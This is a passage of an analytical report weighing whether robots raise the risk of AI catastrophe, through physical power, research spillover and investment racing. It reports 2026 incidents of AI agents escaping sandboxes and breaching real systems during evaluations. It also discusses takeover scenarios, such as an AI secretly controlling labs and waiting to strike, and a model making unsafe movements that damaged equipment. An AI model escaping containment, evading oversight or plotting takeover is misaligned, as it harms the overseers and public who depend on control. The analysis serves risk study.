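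The absence of robotics from the thresholds is only modest evidence that robots are safe. OpenAI tracks a capability if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A robot that usually fails to screw in a light bulb would not meet these criteria, but a much better one might. The frameworks also measure what a model can do, while the danger of a robot fleet depends on how many robots there are and who commands them, which testing a single model would not reveal. Companies that hope to sell robots also have a commercial reason not to list them as a grave danger, though they do list capabilities that they already sell, such as programming and help with biology.

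### Where harm has arisen so far

In 2026, AI agents broke into real systems while companies were testing them, using only software. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes a series of incidents in which models from leading laboratories escaped their safeguards and sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. In one, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that Anthropic later found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

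As a result, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. The company also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework to suit more capable models. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework warns that a model at this level could lead to a catastrophe through the hacking of military or industrial systems.

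All this is better evidence than a thought experiment could be that software agents can get out of their makers' control. It is much stronger evidence that they could carry out the early stages of a takeover, such as escaping a test environment and entering somebody else's computers, than that they could carry out the later ones, such as holding territory or defeating an army.

The incident record is also weak evidence about how dangerous robots would be. Companies run AI agents on computers far more widely than they run capable robots, so most incidents would involve software even if each robot were as risky as each agent. A fair comparison would use incidents per hour of work, but too few capable robots work unsupervised to measure that rate yet. Models' hacking skills could also be used on robots. If models keep getting better at finding security flaws, every connected machine becomes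 easier to hijack, so the same progress that could make robots less necessary for a catastrophe could also make them more dangerous.

Public discussion has focused on software too. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* describes four widely discussed disasters: nuclear war, biological weapons, misaligned AI, and a takeover of the internet. All four could begin without robots, although a misaligned AI that turned the Earth into paper clip factories, as in a famous thought experiment, would eventually need many machines.

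Some of these scenarios have obvious gaps. RAND researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not currently cause the use of nuclear weapons because command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if militaries built AI into their decisions or an AI gained unauthorized access. In RAND's account of a biological attack, humans still oversee and carry out the work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within months and cause billions of dollars in damage. Some experts consider that far-fetched, and that much damage would fall well short of a catastrophe as this report uses the term. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments are science fiction and help AI labs recruit.

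### Can software obtain enough physical power?

A more detailed objection is that takeover stories assume the AI has physical power without explaining where it comes from. Critics doubt every stage of the usual story, in which an AI invents a new weapon, hires people online to make it, and strikes before anyone notices.

Besides intelligence, inventing a weapon takes special materials, precise factories, repeated tests and skills that people learn only by doing the work. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI could shorten the design work, but it would still have to wait for experiments, deliveries and construction. A new biological weapon would need testing on living organisms because nobody has enough data to simulate all its effects. Critics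 also reject comparisons with AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that learned to play Go at a superhuman level by playing against itself. Go has fixed rules and a computer can play millions of games by itself, but a biologist needs physical experiments to check a guess about a virus.

Recruiting people would also be difficult. Historical conquerors relied on personal presence and on followers who believed in them. An AI that worked through a human front man would depend on that person's loyalty, and one that relied on money could lose access to it if a government froze its accounts. If the AI held territory, other countries could blockade it.

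Defenders of this view have answers to many of these objections. People who understand a task well can do it much faster than beginners, so a superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than human engineers do. It could also choose among many possible technologies and would need only one to work. Advisers have often held power through a ruler without a public following, so an AI might not need followers either. And an AI that has learned from vast amounts of human writing and conversation may be good at persuasion even if nobody trained it to persuade.

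The two sides may disagree less about timing than they seem to. One defender of the takeover scenario guesses that going from roughly human-level AI to swarms of microscopic machines would take between a day and five years. The upper end of that range fits the critics' claim that such work takes years. But people would have no chance to respond to a plan that took a day, whereas a five-year plan would have to stay secret, or survive attack, throughout.

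Another reply is that an AI would not need exotic inventions. Ordinary drones, cyberattacks, diseases and robots could kill enormous numbers of people if a sufficiently good strategist coordinated them, much as the Spanish conquered the Aztecs with steel, gunpowder and politics rather than anything miraculous. In one such scenario, an AI secretly controls the systems of all the leading AI companies, persuades one of them to build helpful humanoids and drones, and waits to attack until competing countries have used these to automate their economies and armies.

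This reply is more believable about the weapons, but it gives up much of the software-first position, because the AI now depends on robots that people built and sold. An AI would have to be extraordinarily capable to take over with only a few laboratory assistants and very few machines. Less capable AI would need many more weapons, factories and helpers, and robots could supply some of the labour for all three. So the less capable someone expects AI to be when it first becomes dangerous, the more they should care how many robots exist by then.

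If, as critics argue, an AI cannot take over because it has no way to do skilled physical work, then companies that build robots to do that work are removing an obstacle. Robots would not remove it entirely, since chemical reactions and weapons tests would still take time, but they could run experiments day and night.

### How much a second route adds

Even if an AI could cause a catastrophe without robots, robots could still raise the risk, just as a burglar who might get in through a window is more likely to get in if the door is also open. How much robots add depends on how likely the AI would be to succeed without them.

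Suppose an AI attempts a takeover. Let *s* be the chance that it succeeds without any new robots, and let *r* be the chance that robots would turn a failure into a success. The total chance of success is:

*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*

Robots therefore add (1 − *s*) × *r*. The table sets *r* at 20% and the chance of an attempt at 10%. All its numbers are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Success without new robots (*s*) | Success with them | Added by robots, if there is an attempt | Added to the overall risk |
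|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92% | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| 50% | 60% | 10 points | 1 point |
| 10% | 28% | 18 points | 1.8 points |

The software-first conclusion holds in the top row. If a hostile superintelligence would almost certainly win without robots, adding them hardly matters. In the bottom row, where an AI without robots would probably fail, robots nearly triple its chance of success. Someone who accepts that assumption can't easily dismiss robots, even if they consider the overall danger small. These figures compare a world with many capable robots to one without them, so any single company's contribution would be much smaller.

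*r* is at least as uncertain as *s*. Many obstacles would stop both routes. If investigators who caught the AI breaking into servers would also have stopped it from hijacking robots, *r* might be 4% instead of 20%, and robots would add 2 percentage points in the middle row instead of 10. Existing machines also lower *r*, because an AI that can already seize cars, drones and industrial equipment gains less from humanoids.

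Robots could also make an attempt more likely. An AI that expects to lose might wait or cooperate, but better odds could change its decision. Suppose that in the middle row, robots raised the chance of success from 50% to 60% and also raised the chance of an attempt from 10% to 15%. The overall risk would rise from 5% to 9%, mostly because of the extra attempts.

The same arithmetic applies to people who want to seize power, but *s* is probably much lower for them, because without robots they still depend on soldiers who can refuse orders. The case that software carries most of the danger is therefore weakest for a coup, and strongest for engineered diseases and for an AI far more capable than its opponents.

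## Whether work on robots speeds up general AI

The arithmetic above is based on the assumption that dangerous AI will arrive. If what engineers learn from building robots makes it arrive sooner, people will have less time to learn how to control it. That could raise the risk even if no AI ever uses a robot to hurt anyone. People who think robots add little physical danger should therefore still be concerned about this spillover, which might matter more than the robots themselves.

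### Why a body might help

The embodiment hypothesis holds that intelligence develops through acting in the physical world. Its strong form implies that an AI without a body will never match people at intellectual work. Its weak form says only that a body makes learning faster or more reliable. Many researchers who study child development favour something like the weak form, because children learn a lot from little data while constantly handling things. A toddler who pushes a cup off a table immediately sees what happens and can try again with a different cup, whereas a model trained only on written descriptions of falling cups can't choose what to test next.

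Some people also argue from evolution that general intelligence may have grown out of the machinery for movement, since animals could see and move long before any could do algebra. But AI has developed in nearly the opposite order. As Binder notes, AI systems have begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems in mathematics, and one was so good at hacking that the US government temporarily restricted its export. Models this capable still have trouble picking up a plate. An AI can evidently become very capable, and very dangerous, without a body, so the strong form of the hypothesis is hard to defend.

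The weak form is more plausible. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* proposes that there are far too many possible skills for any AI to memorize them all in advance, so an agent will always have to discover some by trying things. The researchers study this by asking agents to build structures out of simulated blocks. But as the simulation shows, plenty of interaction needs no robot. A programming agent, for example, also tries things when it runs its code and reads the error messages.

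Work on robots might also speed up general AI because training data for robots is scarce. Developers can't download vast numbers of recorded movements from the internet, and a robot's mistakes can damage property or injure people. Developers who want robots to cope with unfamiliar kitchens therefore have strong reasons to invent AI that learns from few examples and keeps learning on the job, which is called continual learning. (A model usually stops learning when its training ends, although it can use notes and examples that someone gives it.) A company that succeeded could sell physical labour across the whole economy, and the same methods might work in AI that has no body. A shortage of advanced chips similarly pushed some companies to find cheaper ways to train language models.

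In June 2026, a final-year mathematics and computer science student considering a career in continual learning for robots asked in an online discussion whether such work would bring AGI closer. One person said yes, citing evolution, and urged the student to choose another career. Another thought that misuse of the research was unlikely and that the student could do a lot of good in robotics. Neither addressed whether AGI would arrive sooner than if the student did something else, which matters most for a career decision. AI companies also want continual learning for office software, because agents are more useful if they don't need the same correction every day. If many people at those companies are already working on the problem, one more roboticist will hardly change when it is solved, unless research on robots leads to a solution that research on office software would not.

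Robot developers can also get around the shortage without a new theory of learning. They can pay operators to record more movements, train robots in simulation, or start from a model that has already learned from text and pictures. One recent advance in learning from few examples came to robotics from language models, which have been able to pick up tasks from a few written examples since about 2020. In August 2026, the startups Generalist and Skild showed models that could complete a task after a single human demonstration, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*.

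Work on robot-like problems has occasionally helped general AI. When OpenAI published a reinforcement learning method called proximal policy optimization in 2017, it tested the method on simulated walking robots and video games, and it later used the method to train ChatGPT. Because the robots were simulated, the research did not depend on anyone having a robot business.

### What robot data has added so far

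New data could matter more than new methods. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding Robots that people in the field had worried that all of their models' flexibility came from the underlying language model, and that robot companies were "just bolting on this very thin layer". He changed his mind because of the company's GEN-1.5 model. When someone asked it to put a block in a bowl covered with paper, it removed the paper first, without being told to. Florence believes the physical data itself is now producing this kind of generalization.

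Florence has a product to sell, and another test on the same task suggests a more modest conclusion. The next day Robocurve, an independent evaluator of robots, found that Anthropic's general-purpose Opus 5 could also get the block into the covered bowl, though it took seven minutes and the specialized model took seven seconds. On this task, the physical data seems to have made the specialized model faster rather than helped it find a solution that a general model couldn't.

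Neither result shows what robot data does to a model's other abilities, such as programming or mathematics. Training a network on narrow new data can damage what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. VLAs keep some of the general knowledge of the models they start from, but they are much smaller than frontier models. Physical Intelligence's first VLA has 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and the largest VLAs in wide use have about 15 billion. Estimates for a frontier model are in the trillions. If a VLA reasons worse than a frontier model, its size could easily be the reason, rather than its robot training.

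In a fair test, researchers would train two copies of the same model, one partly on robot recordings and the other on an equal amount of different data, then compare the two at programming, mathematics and long office tasks. The contests described below can't replace this test because they measure only how well models control robots.

### OpenAI's two robotics teams

OpenAI has twice built up a robotics team and then moved its effort to general models. The first team trained its robotic hand in a simulator, varying friction, weight and delay at random so that the hand would cope with the real world. Huxiu's *OpenAI 重新造机器人* (2026) describes this as a way to avoid collecting expensive real data. The hand learned to solve a Rubik's Cube, but the company wound the team down in 2020. Shao's *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026) reports that Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led the research,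 later explained that there was too little robot data and that other methods offered a more efficient path to AGI. OpenAI concentrated on training very large models on text, and released ChatGPT in late 2022.

That episode is some evidence against the embodiment hypothesis, since one of the most important advances in general AI came from a company that had just given up on robots. It also shows that robotics can compete with general AI for people and money. If OpenAI had kept working on its robotic hand, it might have developed ChatGPT later.

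OpenAI rebuilt its robotics team in 2024 and agreed to develop models for the humanoid maker Figure. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 to build its own models. By September 2026, OpenAI was advertising 27 robotics jobs, up from 11 in May. They included gear designers, engineers to develop custom actuators (the motors and gearing that move a robot's joints), and managers for sites with many workstations where operators would record robot data. OpenAI's first robotics team had lacked this data.

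Then, in November, OpenAI disbanded the stand-alone team. Its researchers joined the main research group under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and its applied robotics and hardware staff joined a larger product organization under Greg Brockman, the president. OpenAI told Shao that at the start of the year its researchers had expected to build robot models on Sora, its video generator, because making realistic video requires some modeling of how objects behave. They changed their minds after general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, sees the decision as a sign that OpenAI considers robotics "no longer a special problem".

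The company had other reasons to reorganize. It had reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter, was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and had already closed Sora to free computing power for its main products. OpenAI could have made the same decision to save money or because it trusted general models, so the reorganization is weak evidence by itself. The change could even make spillover more likely, because robotics researchers now work alongside the people who train OpenAI's frontier models. Those people are well placed to find out whether robot recordings help general AI.

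### Claude and the robot dog

Project Fetch, Anthropic's experiment with a four-legged robot, is better evidence because it repeated the same tasks with a newer model. In the first phase, Ilie and colleagues randomly assigned eight Anthropic researchers to two teams, one with Claude and one without AI help. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's best model at the time, could not do the work alone. Like the team without AI help, it had trouble even connecting to the robot.

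In the second phase, Ilie and colleagues gave Opus 4.7 three attempts. A researcher plugged in the laptop, typed the first prompt and approved commands, but otherwise left the model alone. The model finished in minutes what had taken the human teams hours, and it used about 1,000 lines of code, while the team with Claude had written more than 10,000.

These are very large gains in under a year, even considering that each time comes from a single small team of non-experts. But nearly all of the work was programming. The tasks involved finding and reading the robot's sensors and writing code to steer it and detect a ball. The model didn't have to work out how each leg should move. Opus 4.7 failed only at fetching the beach ball, which required quick physical corrections. The robot was capable of this, since a researcher with more robotics experience later wrote a program that fetched the ball.

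Since the gains came from general scaling, a company that wanted only a better programmer got a better robot programmer as well.

Direct control of robots improved more slowly at first. When Anthropic tested several generations of Claude on robot arms, four-legged robots and humanoids, the overall score rose from 0.115 for Opus 4 to 0.389 for Mythos Preview. But none of the frontier models could control a humanoid without a separate pretrained controller. On LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for a simulated arm, Mythos Preview succeeded 5.5% of the time when it moved the arm directly, while MolmoAct, a specialized VLA, scored 86%.

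Part of the difficulty may have been seeing where objects were. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) describes a general agent that received information about the state of the simulation that a real robot would not have. Its success rates on three sets of tasks ranged from 84.9% to 96%, close to those of VLAs that had learned from up to 100 demonstrations per task. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that general models could plan these tasks well before they could carry them out from camera images.

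### Astra against specialized robot models

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and roboticists soon noticed how much better it was at moving objects. When Robocurve tested models on putting a block in a bowl, Anthropic's Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, a paper by Anthropic researchers (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026), states as fact that Astra beat state-of-the-art vision-language-action models (VLAs) at manipulation. The two studies it cites support a narrower claim.

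In the larger comparison, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. At each turn, Astra received three camera images and the position of the robot's two arms, and replied with a target for one or both hands. Ordinary software worked out how to move the joints to reach it, and no trained robot model helped. Astra then saw the result and chose again, for up to 100 turns. It attempted each task 50 times, and the paper compared these 2,100 attempts with the published scores of 40 specialized models.

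Astra came first, with an average success rate of 22.48%. The best specialized model, DM0.5, had 19.34%. These are their success rates on each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% |
| Generalization, with standard and randomized scenes | 30.50% | 10.95% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% |
| Many steps | 8.25% | 19.50% |
| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% |
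| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% |

DM0.5 won three of the five categories. Without the open-ended tasks, it would have averaged about 23.7% and Astra about 20.4%, so the overall ranking depends on how much weight the test gives to understanding instructions. Astra also received a written description of each task and its scoring, which the specialized models did not have. According to Understanding Robots, Astra held first place only briefly.

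Even so, the result is remarkable for a model that Zhang and colleagues did not train on the tasks. Two other general models did far worse with the same controls. GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.88% of the time and DeepSeek-Flash 1.92%, so the software that turned targets into movements cannot explain Astra's lead.

Astra did best on tasks that require working out what somebody wants. It solved 40% of tasks that involved arranging the answer to an equation, while no specialized model solved any. It was weakest at touching things accurately, inserting tubes into a rack 0% of the time and building a tower 2% of the time, compared with 59.3% and 78.7% for the best specialized models. In one attempt at the tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next. In a mahjong task, it could pick out the right tile but never completed the task, while a specialized model succeeded 90% of the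 time.

Tests on real robots show the same weakness. Huxiu reports that in Robocurve's trials, Astra picked and placed a block in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a puzzle piece in only 2 of 20. Zhang and colleagues had to stop their real-world trials because Astra kept choosing unsafe movements, some of which damaged equipment.

Some of these failures may come from poor camera views rather than poor control. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra tried to put a flower in a vase with one arm, but the arm's camera never showed the mouth of the vase, and Astra dropped the flower beside it. With two arms, it moved the free one until that arm's camera showed the opening, and then put the flower in.

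The other study that Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite is by Yang, Khetan and Zhang of Nvidia, who tested Astra on a set of simulated tasks called RoboLab-120. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) reports these results:

| Controller | Success rate | Speed and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, working in a continuous programming session | 74.8% | About $36.40 per success |
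| Astra, choosing movements directly | 66.3% | About 18.6 seconds per decision, $1.96 per success |
| Best specialized model on the public leaderboard | 51.0% | Not listed |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | Milliseconds per decision |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | Milliseconds per decision |

Nvidia ran the last two models itself but took the 51.0% from the leaderboard, so comparisons with that figure are less exact. Astra's lead is much wider here than on RoboDojo. But it takes 18 seconds between movements, which is too slow for tasks like catching a falling glass.

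Specialized models can fail badly outside the conditions they were trained on. In a safety experiment, Robocurve ran Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the specialized model MolmoAct2 on the same pair of physical robot arms. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted, Fable 34 of 80 and MolmoAct2 6 of 71.

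### What specialized models still contribute

Combining the two kinds of model can work better than choosing one. The Galbot Team, from a Chinese robot company, had Astra choose targets and prepare the robot's position before π0.5 took over the movement. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reports a 48% success rate for this combination on selected RoboDojo tasks. The combination used 625 million tokens across 50 attempts, compared with 1.13 billion when Astra did everything. On its own, Astra struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robotic hand when moving an object around inside it.

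Specialized models may also be better at learning from examples. Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one successful demonstration before some of its tasks. Its success rate fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the demonstration included images, and to 12.9% when it was only text. *VICTR* (2026) reports that ten demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5. Developers of frontier models could therefore still learn something from robotics about learning from examples. The potential for spillover is small, though, because Astra might have understood the examples but been unable to move accurately enough to use them.

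General models keep improving in the meantime. In late November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them write code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it upright. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100, up from 46.1 for GPT-6 Astra, which is less than three months older. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5, up from 29.1 for Fable 5.1. But no model got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The models could not make the robot's fingers grip, so it had to squeeze a box between its palms to move it.

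Some of the slowness is easy to fix. In a separate experiment on real robot arms, Robocurve kept the same AI model but gave Astra tools to adjust its speed and send several commands at once. Its success rate at standing three bottles upright rose from five in ten to ten in ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4.

Zhang and colleagues gave Astra no robot training of their own, but how much robot data OpenAI included in its original training is unknown. This gap is very important because if OpenAI used a lot, Astra's skill would partly be a product of robotics, and the model would be a possible example of spillover. There is some reason to think the skill is more general. At Astra's release, OpenAI also showed it building detailed 3D models of houses, circuit boards and a car transmission, which takes much the same sense of space as placing a block.

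### Why general AI might bring robots with it

Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Animators and mechanical engineers need to reason about space and predict how objects will behave, and some remote work requires control in real time. Machines good enough for such an AI to control have existed for decades. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated on patients through machines. Companies have rarely built general-purpose machines for remote control because a human operator usually costs as much as a worker on site. Binder expects companies to build more of them once a cheap and competent AI can replace the human operator.

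The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on a demanding definition of AGI. Operating a robot from another room is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can operate a robot. An AI could be dangerous well before it meets this standard. Astra can break into well-protected computer systems, but it can't reliably fit a puzzle piece. If AI becomes able to attempt a takeover while it is still this clumsy, robot companies could meaningfully improve its physical abilities, even though later models would have learned to control robots anyway.

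Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, raised another objection, telling Understanding Robots that Astra would not take over everything in robotics because it reacts too slowly and is far too large to run on a robot. Shi also expects robots to need small specialized models that work without a constant internet connection. Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs a robotics startup, says robot companies have another advantage because their machines have been building up experience in factories and other real workplaces.

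But a general model doesn't have to move every joint itself if it can build the system that does. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to play a piano with two simulated robotic hands. Astra wrote a program that sent 45 joint commands every twentieth of a second, then improved the program by practising in the simulator. Astra could never have chosen those movements one at a time. If future models can do the same for other tasks, they could supply robots with fast controllers without much help from a separate robotics industry, though somebody would still have to build the robots.

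### Which way the influence runs

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that general AI speeds up robotics much more than robotics speeds up general AI. Robot models start out as general models, and frontier models have become useful robot controllers, apparently as a by-product of other progress. The case that robotics speeds up general AI rests mostly on argument and analogy, plus a few results that concern only robot tasks.

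Even a small spillover from robotics could speed up general AI, depending on where the money and people come from. Suppose an AI company moves 100 researchers from general models to robots, and a fifth of what they discover also helps general models. General AI loses the equivalent of 80 researchers' work, so the move slows it down. If a startup instead hires 100 mechanical engineers who would never have worked on general AI, the same spillover speeds it up. Robotics startups could therefore speed up general AI more than a robotics division inside OpenAI or Google, even if their discoveries are less useful to general models.

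The training experiment described earlier could overturn this conclusion. If a frontier model trained on robot recordings were clearly better at programming or long office tasks than an otherwise identical model, and its advantage grew with more recordings, every leading AI company would have a reason to use robots to collect data. A published account of Astra's training that traced its wider gains to robot data would have much the same effect. So would a continual learning method that roboticists invented and frontier developers adopted, unless those developers were already close to finding it themselves.

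## Whether the robotics business intensifies racing

Robotics could bring dangerous AI closer without producing any useful ideas, simply by making companies and governments hurry. The argument has five steps:

1. Companies and investors expect robots to earn a great deal of money.
2. They invest in robotics now to get a share of it.
3. The money buys AI chips and hires researchers.
4. Rivals spend more so as not to fall behind.
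5. Some of these companies or governments then take less care with powerful AI than they otherwise would have.

There are good figures for investment and rough ones for chips. The last step, on which the link to catastrophe depends, is mostly conjecture.

### How much money is going into robots

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, calls robotics the technology industry's first chance to enter $50 trillion of industries it has barely touched, according to HeadTopics' *ロボット・フィジカルAI企業の資金調達、2026年上半期に334億ドルで2025年通年を上回る*. Current sales are tiny by comparison. The investment manager Payden & Rygel (2026) puts the market for autonomous humanoids at less than $250 million in 2025. Smart Analytics Global expects humanoid revenue of about $1.6 billion in 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid Robots, a new Gemini and OpenAI's house of disorder* (2026). Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where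 Autonomy Works*, estimate the much larger market for industrial robots at about $40 billion, but most of those machines follow fixed routines.

Investors are therefore paying for what robots might do later. They valued the humanoid maker Figure at $2.6 billion in early 2024 and at $39 billion nineteen months later. The later valuation is about 24 times the revenue forecast for the whole humanoid industry this year. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* explains that investors were buying a chance that AI with a body would become a platform for many other businesses.

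By mid-2026, startups building robot foundation models had raised at least $7.9 billion, and humanoid startups had raised at least another $10.8 billion. These are totals since each company began, not yearly spending. The first figure includes $1.23 billion for World Labs, which makes models of three-dimensional scenes for several uses, only one of which is robotics.

Yearly funding estimates vary widely because analysts define the field differently. Minfin's *Кінець шоу з гуманоїдами* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that covers only general-purpose robots. F-Prime's *State of Robotics H1 2025* (2025) has a similar category but leaves out Chinese companies. HeadTopics reports figures from the data firm PitchBook that include military manufacturers, while the investor Prosus Ventures (2026) counts venture funding for all kinds of robotics.

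| Estimate | What it covers | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | General-purpose robotics | About $9 billion | About $21 billion, January to August |
| F-Prime | General-purpose robotics in the US, Europe and Israel | $4.9 billion (projected) | None |
| PitchBook | Robotics and physical AI, including defence | $28.7 billion | $33.4 billion, January to June |
| Prosus Ventures | All robotics venture funding | None | $55 billion by August |

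Anduril, which makes weapons, and Saronic, which builds autonomous ships, account for a fifth of PitchBook's total for 2026. McKinsey's estimate is the most useful here because it leaves out most investment that has little to do with robot foundation models. It shows investment more than doubling, with four months of the year left.

### How that compares with spending on general AI

In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*. Its data-centre revenue was roughly $1.2 billion a day, which over 16 days equals the total that the robot-model and humanoid startups had raised.

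The comparison is unfair because it sets one industry's savings against another's sales. Yearly rates give a better comparison. If investment continued at McKinsey's pace, general-purpose robotics would receive about $31.5 billion in a year, while Nvidia's data-centre sales would come to about $430 billion, nearly 14 times as much. This comparison is still imperfect, because it sets investment against customer spending and not all of Nvidia's chips run general AI.

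Startup fundraising allows a more direct comparison. Payden & Rygel put spending on generative AI startups (those whose models produce text, images or code) at over $40 billion in 2025, more than four times McKinsey's figure for general-purpose robotics. The gap is smaller among newer companies. Business Today's *China overtakes US in robotics race with 15 new unicorn startups* (2026) lists 36 AI startups that first reached a value of $1 billion this year, together worth $73.5 billion, and 23 such robotics startups, together worth $39.9 billion. Robotics is a large part of the startup business, but startups buy only a small share of the world's AI chips.

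The funding counts also leave out what large companies spend on robots internally. These budgets could be large, but Google, Tesla, Nvidia and OpenAI mostly keep them secret. Samsung has disclosed that it is putting 19 trillion won, or about $14 billion, into a new robotics division. That is more than the humanoid startups had raised combined, though Samsung will probably spend it over several years. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's job advertisements in September 2026 described it as a growing hardware company and mentioned plans for high-volume manufacturing. Factories cost far more than a research team, so OpenAI's spending could rise steeply if it carries out those plans.

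### How many chips robots need

Spending on gearboxes does little to speed up general AI, so the number of chips that robotics uses matters more than the total investment. Robot developers rarely publish how much computing power they use, but a rough estimate is possible.

In November 2025, the startup Generalist released GEN-0, a model trained on more than 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says this was about ten times as much data as any earlier robot model had used. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters went through 270,000 hours of recordings once, receiving ten images a second at 256 tokens each. It would process about 2.5 trillion tokens, and its training would take:

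6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²³ calculations

The number of images and the tokens per image are guesses, and the estimate leaves out failed experiments and practice in simulators. But even a large error would leave a wide gap between the robot model and frontier models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 frontier model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, about 5,000 times as many as the robot model. If the estimate for the robot model were ten times too low, Grok 4 would still have needed about 500 times as many.

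Robot companies have little reason to use larger language models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) notes that the small vision-language models inside robots are already good enough at their tasks, such as recognizing objects and understanding commands. Most robotics companies therefore focus on collecting their own data and scaling up their own models.

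The robots add little to demand for chips so far. If each of the roughly 60,000 humanoids expected to ship in 2026 carried $5,000 worth of chips, the total would be $300 million, or about six hours of Nvidia's data-centre sales.

Robotics companies' demand for chips could grow quickly. Generalist found that its models improved predictably with more data and computing power, as language models do. Its next model, GEN-1, averaged 99% success on several tasks that require dexterity, up from 64% for GEN-0. If that pattern continues, robotics companies will have a strong reason to buy many more chips. But something other than chips may limit them first. Humanoid Guide's *Compute Is Destiny* (2026) describes a panel at which developers of robots and of other AI disagreed about whether the main constraint was computing power, model design, energy or artificial training data.

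Robots could also increase demand for chips by using frontier models. Rivière and Denain report that Figure's robots already use OpenAI's models for tasks such as deciding where objects belong, and that Musk plans to have Grok direct Tesla's Optimus. In simulated tests by Yang, Khetan and Zhang of Nvidia, GPT-6 Astra cost about $1.96 per successful task when it chose movements directly. At that rate, the model would cost about $72,000 a year for a robot completing 100 such tasks a day, and 60,000 such robots would bring in $4.3 billion a year. Few customers would pay that much for a machine slower than a person, so prices would have to fall a long way first. But this is the most direct way robots could fund frontier AI, and it would benefit the companies whose models pose the greatest risks.

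### Whether companies take less care

Robotics companies respond to one another. Samsung created its new division in July to speed up its plans for humanoids. LG is developing a humanoid with Nvidia and expects to show it in early 2027. In November, Agile Robots and Genesis AI raised $500 million each, although Genesis is only starting to scale up its technology.

The race to build robots could make the robots themselves more dangerous. A company that rushes a humanoid to market may leave security flaws that let attackers hijack it. Such flaws would raise the risk of an AI catastrophe even if the race had no effect on general AI.

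It is much harder to show that the robotics business makes companies rush frontier models. A company might release a model before finishing its safety tests to win contracts with robot makers, but no clear case is known. The largest AI companies already have stronger reasons to rush, because they are competing for customers who use AI for desk work. OpenAI broke up its stand-alone robotics team in November, which suggests that competition in general AI can take resources away from robotics when money is short.

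Musk's companies may be an exception. If Optimus depends on Grok, a delay to Grok could also delay the robots, and Tesla has promised its investors many of them. This would give Musk an extra reason to release new versions of Grok quickly, though how much it affects his decisions is unknown.

### The United States and China

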